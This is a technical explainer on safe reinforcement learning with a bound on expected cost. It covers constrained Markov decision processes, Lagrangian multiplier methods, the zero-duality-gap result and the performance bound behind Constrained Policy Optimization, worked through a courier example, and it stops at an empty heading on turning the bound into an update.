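# Safe reinforcement learning with a bound on expected cost: constrained policy optimization and other model-free methods

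## The constrained problem and the expected cost J^C

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (for a walking robot, the positions and speeds of its joints), takes an action, and receives a number, called the reward, that is high when the task is going well. The action also changes the state, usually partly at random. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point. The policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state and is now usually a neural network. The agent learns by adjusting the policy to increase the average total reward per episode.

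That procedure does not rule out harmful ways of earning reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product, which may try motions that damage the arm, the plant around it or the people working nearby. A designer could subtract a penalty for damage from the reward, but would then have to decide how many finished products a broken arm is worth. Safe reinforcement learning with a cost constraint keeps reward and damage separate. At each step the environment returns a second number, the cost, which is high when something unwanted happens, and the designer limits how much cost the policy may accumulate on average.

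### The formal statement

The underlying mathematical object is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution μ over starting states, and the transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action and not on anything earlier. The usual score for a policy is its expected discounted reward,

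J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and E is the average over all the episodes the policy could produce. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, shrinks the weight of later steps. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is a Markov decision process with one or more added cost functions, each with a limit. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) traces the idea to work by Kallenberg in 1983 and Ross in 1985. Most later papers cite Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Altman considers a single controller with several objectives, which minimizes one cost while keeping the others under given bounds. Routledge, the publisher, gives delays, loss probabilities and throughput as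 examples in its description of the book, all of which matter in running a communication network.

Reinforcement learning papers keep Altman's structure but usually maximize a reward where he minimizes a cost. The expected cost of a policy has the same form as its expected reward,

J^C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ],

with cₜ the cost at step t, and the problem is to

maximize J(π) over all policies π, subject to J^C(π) ≤ d.

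The number d is the cost limit. A policy is feasible if its expected cost is at most d, and otherwise the amount by which its expected cost exceeds d is the violation. The definition allows any number of costs, each with its own limit, though Achiam and colleagues use only one in their experiments. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) still starts from the same two lines.

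The meaning of J^C depends on the cost function. A common choice is a cost of 1 for every step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, which makes J^C the expected (discounted) number of unsafe steps. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven ways of writing a safety constraint and count the bound on expected cumulative cost among the most popular. They attribute this to its close fit with the reward objective, since any technique a method uses to estimate or improve J can also be applied to J^C.

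That includes the value functions on which most learning methods run. For a fixed policy π, the cost value V^C(s) is the expected discounted cost from state s onward. The action value Q^C(s,a) is the same quantity when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. Their difference,

A^C(s,a) = Q^C(s,a) − V^C(s),

is the cost advantage. It measures how much more future cost an action brings than the policy's own average in that state, so a negative value marks an action that is safer than usual. Averaged over the policy's own choices in a state, A^C is always zero. J^C itself is the average of V^C over the starting states.

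### A courier with two routes

For example, a courier might make one delivery a day and choose between two routes. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and has an expected cost of 4, where cost measures danger to pedestrians. The slow route earns 6 and has an expected cost of 1. The limit d on expected cost is 2. Each day is an episode with one state and one decision, so discounting has no effect.

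A policy here is a single number p, the probability of taking the fast route. Its expected reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p, and its expected cost is 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p. The constraint 1 + 3p ≤ 2 gives p ≤ 1/3. Since expected reward rises with p, the best choice is p = 1/3, with an expected reward of 6 + 4/3 ≈ 7.33 and an expected cost of 2.

Now suppose the courier must choose one route for good. The fast route costs 4 and is infeasible. The slow route is feasible, earns 6, and leaves half of the permitted cost unused. The randomized policy earns 1.33 more because it spends that allowance. The two fixed routes are two points on a chart of cost against reward, mixing them reaches every point on the line between, and the limit cuts that line somewhere in the middle. Without a constraint nobody would need the middle of the line, because an average of two rewards is never higher than the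 larger of them. (The limit still binds only the average over days. On the fast days the courier's expected cost is 4, twice the limit.)

Under the best policy in this example, V^C is 2 and Q^C is 4 for the fast route and 1 for the slow one, so the cost advantages are +2 and −1. Weighted by the policy's probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, they average to zero. The advantages depend on the policy. For a courier who always goes slowly, V^C is 1 and the fast route has a cost advantage of +3.

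In this example, assigning each route a single reward cannot replace the constraint. If one route has the higher reward, the optimum is to take it every day, and if the rewards are equal, every value of p is equally good, including the infeasible ones. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) concludes that a CMDP cannot in general be converted to an ordinary decision process with the same states and actions. This counts against a narrow reading of Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", on which one scalar reward can express any goal.

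The same post gives an example of a stranger effect. There are two states, left and right, and only the first step counts. On the left, the agent can stay, for no reward and no cost, or cross over, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. On the right, it can only stay, for a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The limit on expected cost is zero. An agent that always starts on the left can never cross. If it starts on the left three times in four, it can cross with probability at most 1/3, because the negative costs from the other quarter of the episodes offset the crossings. If it starts there half the time or less, it should always cross. The best behavior on the left thus depends on how often episodes start on the right. In an ordinary decision process, the best action depends only on what can follow from the present state. This is Bellman's principle of optimality, and standard planning methods rely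 on it. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that a constrained problem can have a unique optimal policy that violates the principle.

### Three ways of adding up cost

Papers on this subject use J^C for at least three different quantities. Theoretical work usually uses the discounted sum above, because it stays finite over an endless run and the proofs rely on it. In experiments, researchers more often report the undiscounted sum of costs over a fixed-length episode, averaged over episodes. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) uses the same symbol for both, defining it as a discounted sum in the theory and as an average episodic sum in the list of measurements.

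Whether the cost is discounted matters when choosing d. An agent with a 2.5% chance of incurring a cost of 1 at every step of a 1,000-step episode has an expected cost per episode of 25 without discounting and about 2.5 with γ = 0.99. Discounting also gives late accidents little weight. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of a collision at the start. Wachi and colleagues use separate discount factors for cost and reward, so that a designer can discount one more heavily than the other.

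For tasks that never reset there is a third version, the long-run average cost per step,

lim (1/N) E[ c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{N−1} ] as N grows without bound.

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, give wireless transmission as a natural example, where an operator wants the lowest average power that keeps the average delay under a bound. They also note, citing Agnihotri and colleagues (2024), that a bound on discounted cost need not enforce the corresponding bound on the long-run average. A policy that incurs no cost for 500 steps and then a cost of 1 at every step forever has a discounted cost of only 0.66 at γ = 0.99, but its long-run average cost is 1, the highest possible if costs run from 0 to 1.

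### Exact solution with a known model

When the sets of states and actions are finite and the transition probabilities are known, a computer can solve the constrained problem exactly. Instead of optimizing over the policy directly, it optimizes over x(s,a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. These state-action frequencies are called the occupancy measure. Expected reward is the sum of x(s,a)r(s,a) over all pairs, and expected cost is the sum of x(s,a)c(s,a). Both are linear in x, although neither is linear in the policy once an episode has more than one decision.

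Not every table of frequencies is possible, because the agent can leave a state only as often as it arrives there. For each state s the frequencies must satisfy

Σₐ x(s,a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′),

where the sum on the right runs over all states s′ and actions a′. The left side counts departures, and the right side counts starts in s plus discounted arrivals from elsewhere. With these equations in place the whole problem is a linear program, that is, the maximization of a linear quantity under linear constraints, for which fast and reliable solvers exist. As the lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* write it, the cost limit is just one more line: the sum of x(s,a)c(s,a) must not exceed d. To recover the policy, divide: the probability of action a in state s is x(s,a) over the total frequency of s.

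That division also shows that the agent doesn't need a memory. Applying it to the frequencies of any policy, even one that uses the entire history, gives a policy that depends only on the current state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows in a short calculation that this new policy has the same frequencies as the original, and hence the same reward and cost. It is therefore enough to consider policies of this kind, called stationary, a result the post credits to Altman.

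The linear program for the courier has two variables, which must sum to 1, and one cost constraint. Its solution is x(fast) = 1/3 and x(slow) = 2/3. More generally, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, published in 1996, proves that with M constraints some optimal stationary policy needs at most M more actions than a policy that never randomizes. So with one constraint and finitely many states, an optimal agent needs to choose randomly between two actions in at most one state.

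An engineer may still prefer a deterministic policy, since it is hard to explain to an investigator why a self-driving car acts at random. But according to the blog post, the best deterministic policy can fall short of the best randomized one by as much as the entire gap in value between the best and worst policies, and deciding whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard. The proof turns a graph into a decision process in which the agent moves along edges and earns 1 each time it leaves a chosen vertex. Two constraints force the discounted total to equal the value that comes from returning to that vertex every N steps, where N is the number of vertices. A deterministic policy can achieve this only by visiting every vertex once per loop. Such a loop is called a Hamiltonian cycle, and finding one is a classic hard problem. If randomized policies are allowed, checking whether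 a feasible policy exists under a single constraint takes polynomial time.

### Learning without a model

Every flow equation contains the transition probabilities, so without them we cannot write down the linear program or even calculate how well a fixed policy performs. *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* describes a radio transmitter whose channel reliability is unknown. For any given rule about when to send and at what power, the average queue length and average power consumption cannot be calculated and have to be measured by transmitting.

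One response is to learn the missing table of transition probabilities. The algorithm of Yu and colleagues estimates them by counting observed transitions and replans with the estimates at intervals, which makes it a model-based method. Model-free methods never build the table. They adjust the policy directly from sampled actions, states, rewards and costs. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) uses this setting, where the agent has no access to the transition, reward or cost functions and learns only from the trajectories it has experienced.

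The number of states is another reason to work this way. The simplest robot in the experiments of Achiam and colleagues, a moving point, has a state of nine numbers. Dividing each number into ten levels would give a billion states, and the linear program would need at least one variable for each. Their simulated humanoid has a state of 102 numbers. At that scale, the exact method would be impractical even with a perfect model.

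A model-free learner cannot be certain that a policy satisfies J^C(π) ≤ d, whereas a solver with a correct model can verify this before anyone runs the policy. The learner can use samples to estimate the cost of policies it has already run, but to judge a new one it must extrapolate from data that a different policy produced. Achiam and colleagues identify this step, off-policy evaluation, as what makes a constrained update difficult in practice.

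Estimating the cost of the current policy is simpler. The estimate is the mean of the total discounted costs C₁, …, Cₙ from n episodes. Its standard error, the typical distance between this mean and the true J^C, is approximately s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the episode costs. If the courier follows the best policy for ten days and records costs of 5, 1, 0, 3, 2, 6, 1, 1, 4 and 0, the mean is 2.3 and the standard deviation is 2.11, so the standard error is 2.11/√10 ≈ 0.67. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.8. The true value is 2, exactly at the limit, but the interval also includes costs well below the limit and costs more than 50% above it.

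Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 450 days, and the learner needs a new estimate after each change to the policy. The standard error can also be misleadingly small. Li and colleagues observe that cost distributions in safe reinforcement learning tend to be heavy-tailed because one accident leads to others. For example, a robot that has hit an obstacle is likely to be in trouble for some time afterwards. If a policy's episodes have zero cost 99% of the time and a cost of 200 otherwise, its expected cost is again 2. But a sample of ten episodes has a 90% chance of containing no accident, in which case both the estimate and its standard error are zero.

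## Learned penalties, 1999 to 2019

The simplest way to add a cost limit to an ordinary reinforcement learning method is to subtract a penalty, λ times the cost, from the reward at every step. The agent will exceed the limit if the weight λ is too small, and may avoid the task altogether if it is too large. Most early methods for constrained learning therefore adjust λ during training, raising it when the policy's expected cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below.

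### The Lagrangian and the multiplier

These methods work with a single function of the policy and the weight, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J^C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The weight λ is the multiplier. The Lagrangian encodes the limit if λ is chosen, after the policy is fixed, to make L as small as possible. For an infeasible policy, L falls without bound as λ grows. For a feasible policy, the minimum is J(π), reached at λ = 0. The policy with the highest minimum therefore solves the constrained problem.

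Learning methods reverse the order and start from λ. For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so maximizing L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc. Call the maximum D(λ). It is never below the best feasible reward, because a feasible policy has J^C(π) ≤ d and hence an L at least as high as its J. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this upper bound as low as possible. The slope of D at λ is d − J^C, where J^C is the expected cost of the best policy for that λ. To go downhill, the learner raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below:

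λ ← max(0, λ + α(J^C − d)).

Here α is a step size, and the maximum keeps λ from turning negative, because a negative λ would reward the agent for incurring cost. Training alternates between improving the policy on r − λc and updating λ with the measured cost.

For the courier, who takes the fast route with probability p, the Lagrangian is 6 + 4p − λ(3p − 1). The coefficient of p is 4 − 3λ, so the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian is to go fast every day when λ is below 4/3 and slowly every day when λ is above it. D(λ) therefore equals 10 − 2λ up to λ = 4/3 and 6 + λ beyond it. Its lowest value, at λ = 4/3, is 22/3 (about 7.33), which equals the expected reward of the best feasible policy, p = 1/3.

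### Why the right penalty is not enough

At λ = 4/3 the fast route scores 10 − 4 × 4/3 ≈ 4.67 after the penalty, and the slow route scores 6 − 4/3 ≈ 4.67. Every p therefore has the same penalized score, including p = 1, whose cost is twice the limit. Knowing the right multiplier is not enough for the courier to choose a p that meets the limit.

Csaba Szepesvári, who wrote *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the belief that the right multiplier solves the problem "the scalarization fallacy". With λ fixed, the penalized problem has a single reward, so some deterministic policy is always optimal for it. If no deterministic policy solves the constrained problem, solving the penalized problem can therefore return a wrong answer. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays the three moves with equal probability, Alice breaks even whatever she does, but only the equal mixture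 protects her if Bob changes his play. Similarly, the courier's p = 1/3 is the only policy for which L stays at 7.33 for every λ.

### A multiplier that keeps moving

If λ keeps adapting, the courier's behavior depends on how quickly the policy responds. Suppose the policy switches immediately to the best route for the current λ, and λ starts at 0 with α = 0.1. Each fast policy exceeds the limit by 2 and raises λ by 0.2, while each slow policy falls 1 below the limit and lowers λ by 0.1. The first seven policies are all fast. After that, λ cycles through 1.3, 1.5 and 1.4, and the courier goes fast at 1.3 and slowly at 1.5 and 1.4.

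Over the cycle the average cost is (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2, which meets the limit, and the average reward is the optimal 7.33. But no single policy is the mixture, and every third one has a cost of 4, double the limit. A smaller α does not help, because the policies still switch between the two routes even when α = 0.01 keeps the multiplier within 0.02 of 4/3.

The average behaves well for a reason that applies beyond the courier. Each update raises λ by at least α(J^C − d), and by more if the maximum with zero takes effect. Adding up K updates and dividing by αK gives

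average of (J^C − d) over K policies ≤ (final λ − initial λ)/(αK).

As long as λ stays bounded, the right side shrinks toward zero. Because feasible policies offset infeasible ones in this sum, we can conclude little from such arguments about any particular policy.

The policy and multiplier can still oscillate when the policy updates more slowly. If p changes at the rate 4 − 3λ and λ at the rate 3p − 1, both in continuous time, the pair circles the point p = 1/3, λ = 4/3 forever, provided it starts close enough to stay within the allowed range. The multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found the same lag while training a simulated four-legged robot. They describe the standard update as integral control, since λ is a running total of past violations, and their remedy adds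 terms for the current violation and its rate of change. Citing a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, they also explain that curvature in the reward and cost functions damps oscillations. The courier example has no such damping because its reward and cost are linear in p.

### Learning at three speeds

In an actor-critic method, the actor is the policy and the critic is an estimate of future reward or cost that guides the policy's updates. Vivek Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, added a learned multiplier and updated the three at different speeds. In this family of algorithms, the critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest. According to Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Finite Time Analysis of Constrained Actor Critic and Constrained Natural Actor Critic*, Borkar's was the first actor-critic algorithm for constrained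 problems with a long-run average cost.

The critic learns fastest and the multiplier λ slowest because the critic can evaluate a policy only if the policy barely changes in the meantime, and the policy can solve the problem with reward r − λc only if λ barely changes. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the usual conditions on the step sizes. The steps must add up to infinity, so that learning never stalls, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that noise averages out. The ratio of the multiplier's step to the policy's must also tend to zero. Steps of 1/k for the multiplier and 1/k^0.6 for the policy, where k is the number of updates, satisfy these conditions. The policy's step is about 16 times the multiplier's after 1,000 updates and about 250 times after a million.

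In the limit, the policy finishes adapting before λ moves noticeably, so the multiplier descends D(λ). This function is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Borkar derives its slope from the envelope theorem of mathematical economics. A small change in λ also changes the best policy, but this change in policy has no first-order effect on D because the original policy was already optimal.

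Borkar proved convergence for lookup tables, which store a separate entry for each state. Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan extended the method to value function approximation in 2012, and Panda and Bhatnagar later bounded the number of samples it needs. Bringing the squared gradient of the Lagrangian below ε takes on the order of ε^(−2.5) samples, up to logarithmic factors, so halving ε takes about 5.7 times as many. The best comparable bound that Panda and Bhatnagar cite for unconstrained actor-critic learning has the same exponent.

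Szepesvári objects that this arrangement slows the wrong variable. The multiplier converges, but at its final value nothing makes the policy settle on the required mixture. He simulated a problem with one state and two actions in which the agent should take the first action exactly half the time. With the multiplier on the slow schedule, it reached its correct value while the policy swung between the two extremes. When he swapped the schedules, only the policy converged.

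The courier example shows why the exchange helps. If p is below 1/3, a fast multiplier drops to zero and the policy drifts toward the fast route. If p is above 1/3, the multiplier rises sharply and pushes the policy back. As the policy's steps shrink, p approaches 1/3. Szepesvári had not seen a complete analysis of this version, and he found the oscillations and slow convergence worrying in such a simple example. A fast multiplier requires a policy that changes gradually. He suspects that other researchers slow the multiplier because the proof is easier and because they can then use any standard algorithm to update the policy.

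### Learned and fixed penalties in larger problems

In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015), Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues applied the scheme to limits on the worst outcomes instead of the average. They used a primal-dual method, which moves the policy's parameters in one direction along the gradient of the Lagrangian and the multiplier in the other. Assuming that some policy stays strictly within the limit, they proved that the method converges to a locally optimal policy, one that no small change improves.

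Tessler and colleagues call their version Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) and use it to train neural networks. The critic learns the value of the penalized reward r − λc, the policy is updated using that estimate, and the multiplier λ is updated most slowly. The multiplier's update uses the measured value of the actual constraint, which may be hard for a critic to learn, such as an average over the episode. The discounted penalty serves only to guide the policy.

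"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" proves that RCPO converges with probability 1 to a feasible policy, provided that every local minimum of the discounted penalty is feasible. The condition is needed because λ can only push the policy to reduce its cost, so a policy stuck at a local minimum above the limit would stay there however large λ became. The paper gives the example of a robot with a limit on motor torque, for which applying no torque is always feasible. The theorem does not guarantee that the final policy is the best feasible one.

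In the main experiment, six simulated robots had to move forward while keeping their average torque below 25%. The table gives torque and reward at the end of training.

| Robot | No penalty | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | Learned λ (RCPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
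| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

No fixed penalty suited all six robots. A penalty of 0.1 was too weak for the swimmer and the humanoid, yet it stopped the half-cheetah from earning any reward. With the learned multiplier, three robots ended within the limit and the other three exceeded it by up to 1.7 percentage points. The learned multiplier did worst on the walker, which earned more than five times as much reward with no penalty and still met the limit, so the ideal multiplier there would have stayed near zero.

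The humanoid used more torque at λ = 100 than at λ = 0. In theory, a larger penalty cannot raise the cost of the best policy, so training was probably not finding the best policy for each λ. The theory of slowly updated multipliers assumes that policy training, which runs faster, succeeds. The penalty also applied to discounted torque, while the table reports the plain average.

### The zero-duality-gap theorem

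In the courier example, the lowest value of D(λ) equals the best feasible reward. In many optimization problems it is higher, and the difference is called the duality gap. With a gap, even a perfect search over λ ends at the wrong value. Non-convex problems typically have a gap, and a constrained decision process is non-convex in the policy. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues nevertheless prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that its gap is zero, including when states and actions are continuous.

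They mainly assume that rewards and costs per step are bounded and that at least one policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit, which is Slater's condition. The courier example satisfies Slater's condition because the slow route costs 1 and the limit is 2. If the limit were 0.5, no policy would be feasible, and every update would raise λ by at least 0.5α.

The proof concerns R(d), the highest expected reward possible under limit d. Averaging the occupancy measures (the state-action frequencies from the linear program) of the best policies for two different limits gives the occupancy measure of some policy. By linearity, that policy's expected reward and cost are the averages of the two original policies' rewards and costs. The graph of R therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points, which means R is concave. Concavity and Slater's condition together imply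 that the duality gap is zero.

For the courier, R(d) = 6 + (4/3)(d − 1) when d is between 1 and 4. The slope, 4/3, is the optimal multiplier, so permitting one more unit of expected cost would increase the reward by about 1.33 units.

The theorem assumes a single set of transition probabilities. If the cost limit must hold under the worst case in a range of possible probabilities, the duality gap can be positive. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap, which falls to zero when the range narrows to one value.

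The theorem also covers every possible policy, while a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues suppose that the network can approximate any policy to within ε, where ε bounds the total difference in action probabilities in each state. The lowest value of the network's dual function then lies below the true optimum by at most

(B₀ + λ′B) ε/(1 − γ),

where B₀ and B bound the size of the reward and the cost per step, and λ′ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. If both bounds and λ′ are 1, ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the shortfall is at most 2, on a scale where the largest possible reward is 100.

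The paper acknowledges that most networks in use do not meet this condition, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. The resulting bell curve cannot represent a policy that steers left or right around an obstacle but never straight ahead, which is a serious limitation where the best policy has to mix two distinct behaviors.

### Can one reward do the job?

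Paternain and colleagues conclude that a constrained problem and a suitably weighted sum of rewards are equivalent, in the sense that they trace the same trade-off curve. Szepesvári, writing five months later, insists that weighting the rewards does not solve the constrained problem. Both are right, because the theorem concerns the optimal values of the two problems, while Szepesvári's objection concerns the policies that achieve them. In the courier example, both optimal values are 7.33, but at λ = 4/3 every policy is optimal for the penalized problem, so solving it does not identify a policy that solves the constrained one.

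The algorithm that Paternain and colleagues analyze has the same limitation. It solves the penalized problem almost exactly for each λ before updating λ. Their convergence theorem bounds D(λ) but doesn't show that the latest policy is feasible. They tested the algorithm on a grid with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap fell to practically zero when they solved each penalized problem exactly. But this is an easy case for the method, because the best policy is almost deterministic.

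*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses duality theory to address the failure of weighted rewards. It cites the zero-gap theorem to rule out non-convexity as the cause. To correct the failure, it adds the multiplier to the state that the agent observes and keeps updating it while the policy runs. A courier following this rule would go fast at λ = 1.3 and slowly at 1.4 and 1.5, so cycling through these values would produce the mixture of fast and slow travel.

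Szepesvári argues against Sutton's reward hypothesis, but he thinks research on single-reward methods should come first because a constrained learner can reuse them with weights that keep changing. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, aims to specify the conditions that goals must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it.

### Violations during training

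All these convergence results concern either the end of training or an average over training. Stooke and colleagues note that if the multiplier adjusts slowly, many infeasible policies may run before the penalty takes full effect. With α = 0.01, the courier's first 67 policies all have a cost of twice the limit.

An earlier method computes the multiplier at each update instead of accumulating it. Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya introduced it in 2007. As Uchibe and Doya, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards*, describe it, the learner follows the gradient of the reward until its estimates show that a constraint has become active. From then on it removes the part of each step that would change the constrained quantity. With g the gradient of the reward and b the gradient of the cost, the remaining step is

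g − (g·b / b·b) b.

For the courier, g is 4 and b is 3. The fraction is 12/9 = 4/3, which is the optimal multiplier. The remaining step is zero, so a courier who reaches p = 1/3 stays there. If a policy has crossed the limit, a second term, the restoration move, pushes it back toward the limit.

In a test with three states and three constraints, this method satisfied the constraints early and found the optimal policy. An agent that maximized the sum of all four rewards broke one constraint. It learned to choose an action with a reward of 2 on the main objective and 1, −1 and 0 on the constrained ones, because the four rewards still added up to 2. In a second test, a simulated robot arm was supposed to avoid a star-shaped object. It touched the star early in training but learned to avoid it after about 1,000 episodes.

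Achiam and colleagues criticize the method for this kind of failure, since projection corrects a policy at the limit but cannot prevent it from becoming unsafe. They say the primal-dual method of Chow and colleagues converges to policies that satisfy the constraints, but that as of 2017 no policy search method for continuous problems could guarantee that every policy during training would satisfy them.

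## The bound behind Constrained Policy Optimization, 2017

Keeping every policy within the cost limit during training requires some assurance about the next policy's cost before the agent runs it. Achiam and colleagues get this assurance from an inequality that bounds the difference between two policies' expected costs, using data from only one of them and a measure of how much their actions differ. They built the training method Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) on this inequality.

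### The performance difference identity

The inequality starts from an exact formula, which Achiam and colleagues credit to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Let π be the current policy and π′ a candidate to replace it. Run π′ for an episode and record the cost advantage A^C of each action, measured against π. On average, the advantage at step t equals

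cₜ + γV^C(sₜ₊₁) − V^C(sₜ),

where V^C is the cost value of π. Now add these terms up, with weight γᵗ on step t. Every V^C except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The episode's total cost minus V^C(s₀) remains, and its average over episodes is J^C(π′) − J^C(π).

The usual way to write this result groups the steps by state. Let

ρ_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

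be the share of discounted time that π spends in state s. (Many papers write it d^π, which is easy to confuse with the cost limit d.) Then

J^C(π′) − J^C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A^C(s,a)], with s drawn from ρ_π′ and a from π′.

This is the performance difference identity. It holds for any two policies, and the same formula with reward advantages gives the difference in expected reward.

The identity is hard to use because its states come from π′, which the agent has not yet run. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) points out that using it to choose a policy is very demanding, because each candidate requires a new estimate of ρ_π′.

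### Borrowing the current policy's states

The remedy is to average over the states that π visits, which the learner has already sampled:

surrogate cost of π′ = J^C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[A^C(s,a)], with s drawn from ρ_π and a from π′.

The actions in the data also come from π, but the learner can correct for that by weighting each action by π′(a|s)/π(a|s). When π′ equals π, the surrogate has the same value and slope as the true expected cost, so it is accurate for very small changes to the policy but can be badly wrong for larger ones.

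Suppose the courier now walks along a street, starting on the sidewalk, with a cost of 1 for every step in the road and γ = 0.9. Under the current policy, the courier never leaves the sidewalk and would return to it immediately from the road, so the expected cost is 0. Under the candidate policy, the courier steps off the sidewalk with probability 0.1 at each step and then stays in the road. Relative to the current policy, stepping into the road and staying there each have a cost advantage of 0.9.

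The surrogate includes only the sidewalk, because the current policy never leaves it. It therefore omits the effect of the more dangerous of the candidate's two changes, the decision to stay in the road. The surrogate estimate of the candidate's cost is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9. In fact the candidate spends 47% of its discounted time in the road, and its expected cost is 4.74. The candidate would meet a limit of 2 according to the surrogate, although its expected cost is more than twice that.

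### How far the visited states can shift

The surrogate's error depends on how much ρ_π′ differs from ρ_π, so Achiam and colleagues bound that difference. They measure the change in behavior by the total variation divergence, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in action probabilities in a state:

D_TV(s) = ½ Σₐ |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)|.

For the courier it is 0.1 on the sidewalk and 1 in the road. Their Lemma 3 says that

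Σₛ |ρ_π′(s) − ρ_π(s)| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · E[D_TV(s)], with s drawn from ρ_π.

The proof treats the state distributions as vectors. Let P_π be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under π, and P_π′ the same for π′. Summing the discounted series gives ρ_π = (1 − γ)(I − γP_π)⁻¹μ, where μ is the distribution of starting states and I is the identity matrix. Subtracting the two versions and rearranging gives

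ρ_π′ − ρ_π = γ (I − γP_π′)⁻¹ (P_π′ − P_π) ρ_π.

The term (P_π′ − P_π)ρ_π on the right is the immediate effect of switching policies for one step from the states that π visits. The absolute values of its entries sum to at most twice the average D_TV, because the next state's distribution cannot change by more than the action's does. The inverse matrix carries this effect into later steps. It equals I + γP_π′ + γ²P_π′² + …, and since multiplying by P_π′ never increases the sum of absolute values, the series multiplies that sum by at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). In the courier example, the lemma allows a shift of up to 1.8, and the actual shift is 0.95.

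One more step turns the shift in states into an error in cost. Let ε be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of π′:

ε = maxₛ |E[A^C(s,a)]|, with a drawn from π′.

A shift in visits can change the average advantage by at most ε times the size of the shift. Combining this with Lemma 3 gives Corollary 2 of the CPO paper:

J^C(π′) ≤ surrogate cost of π′ + 2γε/(1 − γ)² · E[D_TV(s)].

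One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up costs over time, and the other comes from the way the shift in states spreads. For the courier, ε is 0.9, so the last term is 16.2 and the bound on the candidate's cost is 17.1. This bound is correct but useless, because even a courier who stood in the road forever would accumulate a cost of only 10.

The bound uses the average change in behavior over visited states, whereas earlier bounds, by Pirotta and colleagues in 2013 and Schulman and colleagues in 2015, used the largest change in any state. With that maximum, the courier's error term would be 162. Achiam (2016) first proved the version with an average, for rewards, in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*. *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) also compares the two and notes that a maximum can be large because of states that the agent rarely visits. A learner can also estimate an average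 from samples, but it cannot check a maximum over states it has never seen. The improvement is only partial, because ε is still a maximum over all states.

The general theorem allows any function f of the state in place of V^C when computing the advantages. The best choice is the new policy's value function, because it removes the error term and makes the bound an equality. But computing that function requires evaluating every candidate policy, which the surrogate was meant to avoid. Achiam and colleagues call the bounds tight in the sense that both sides are zero when the two policies are identical. The bounds may still be loose when the policies differ.

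### From the bound to an update

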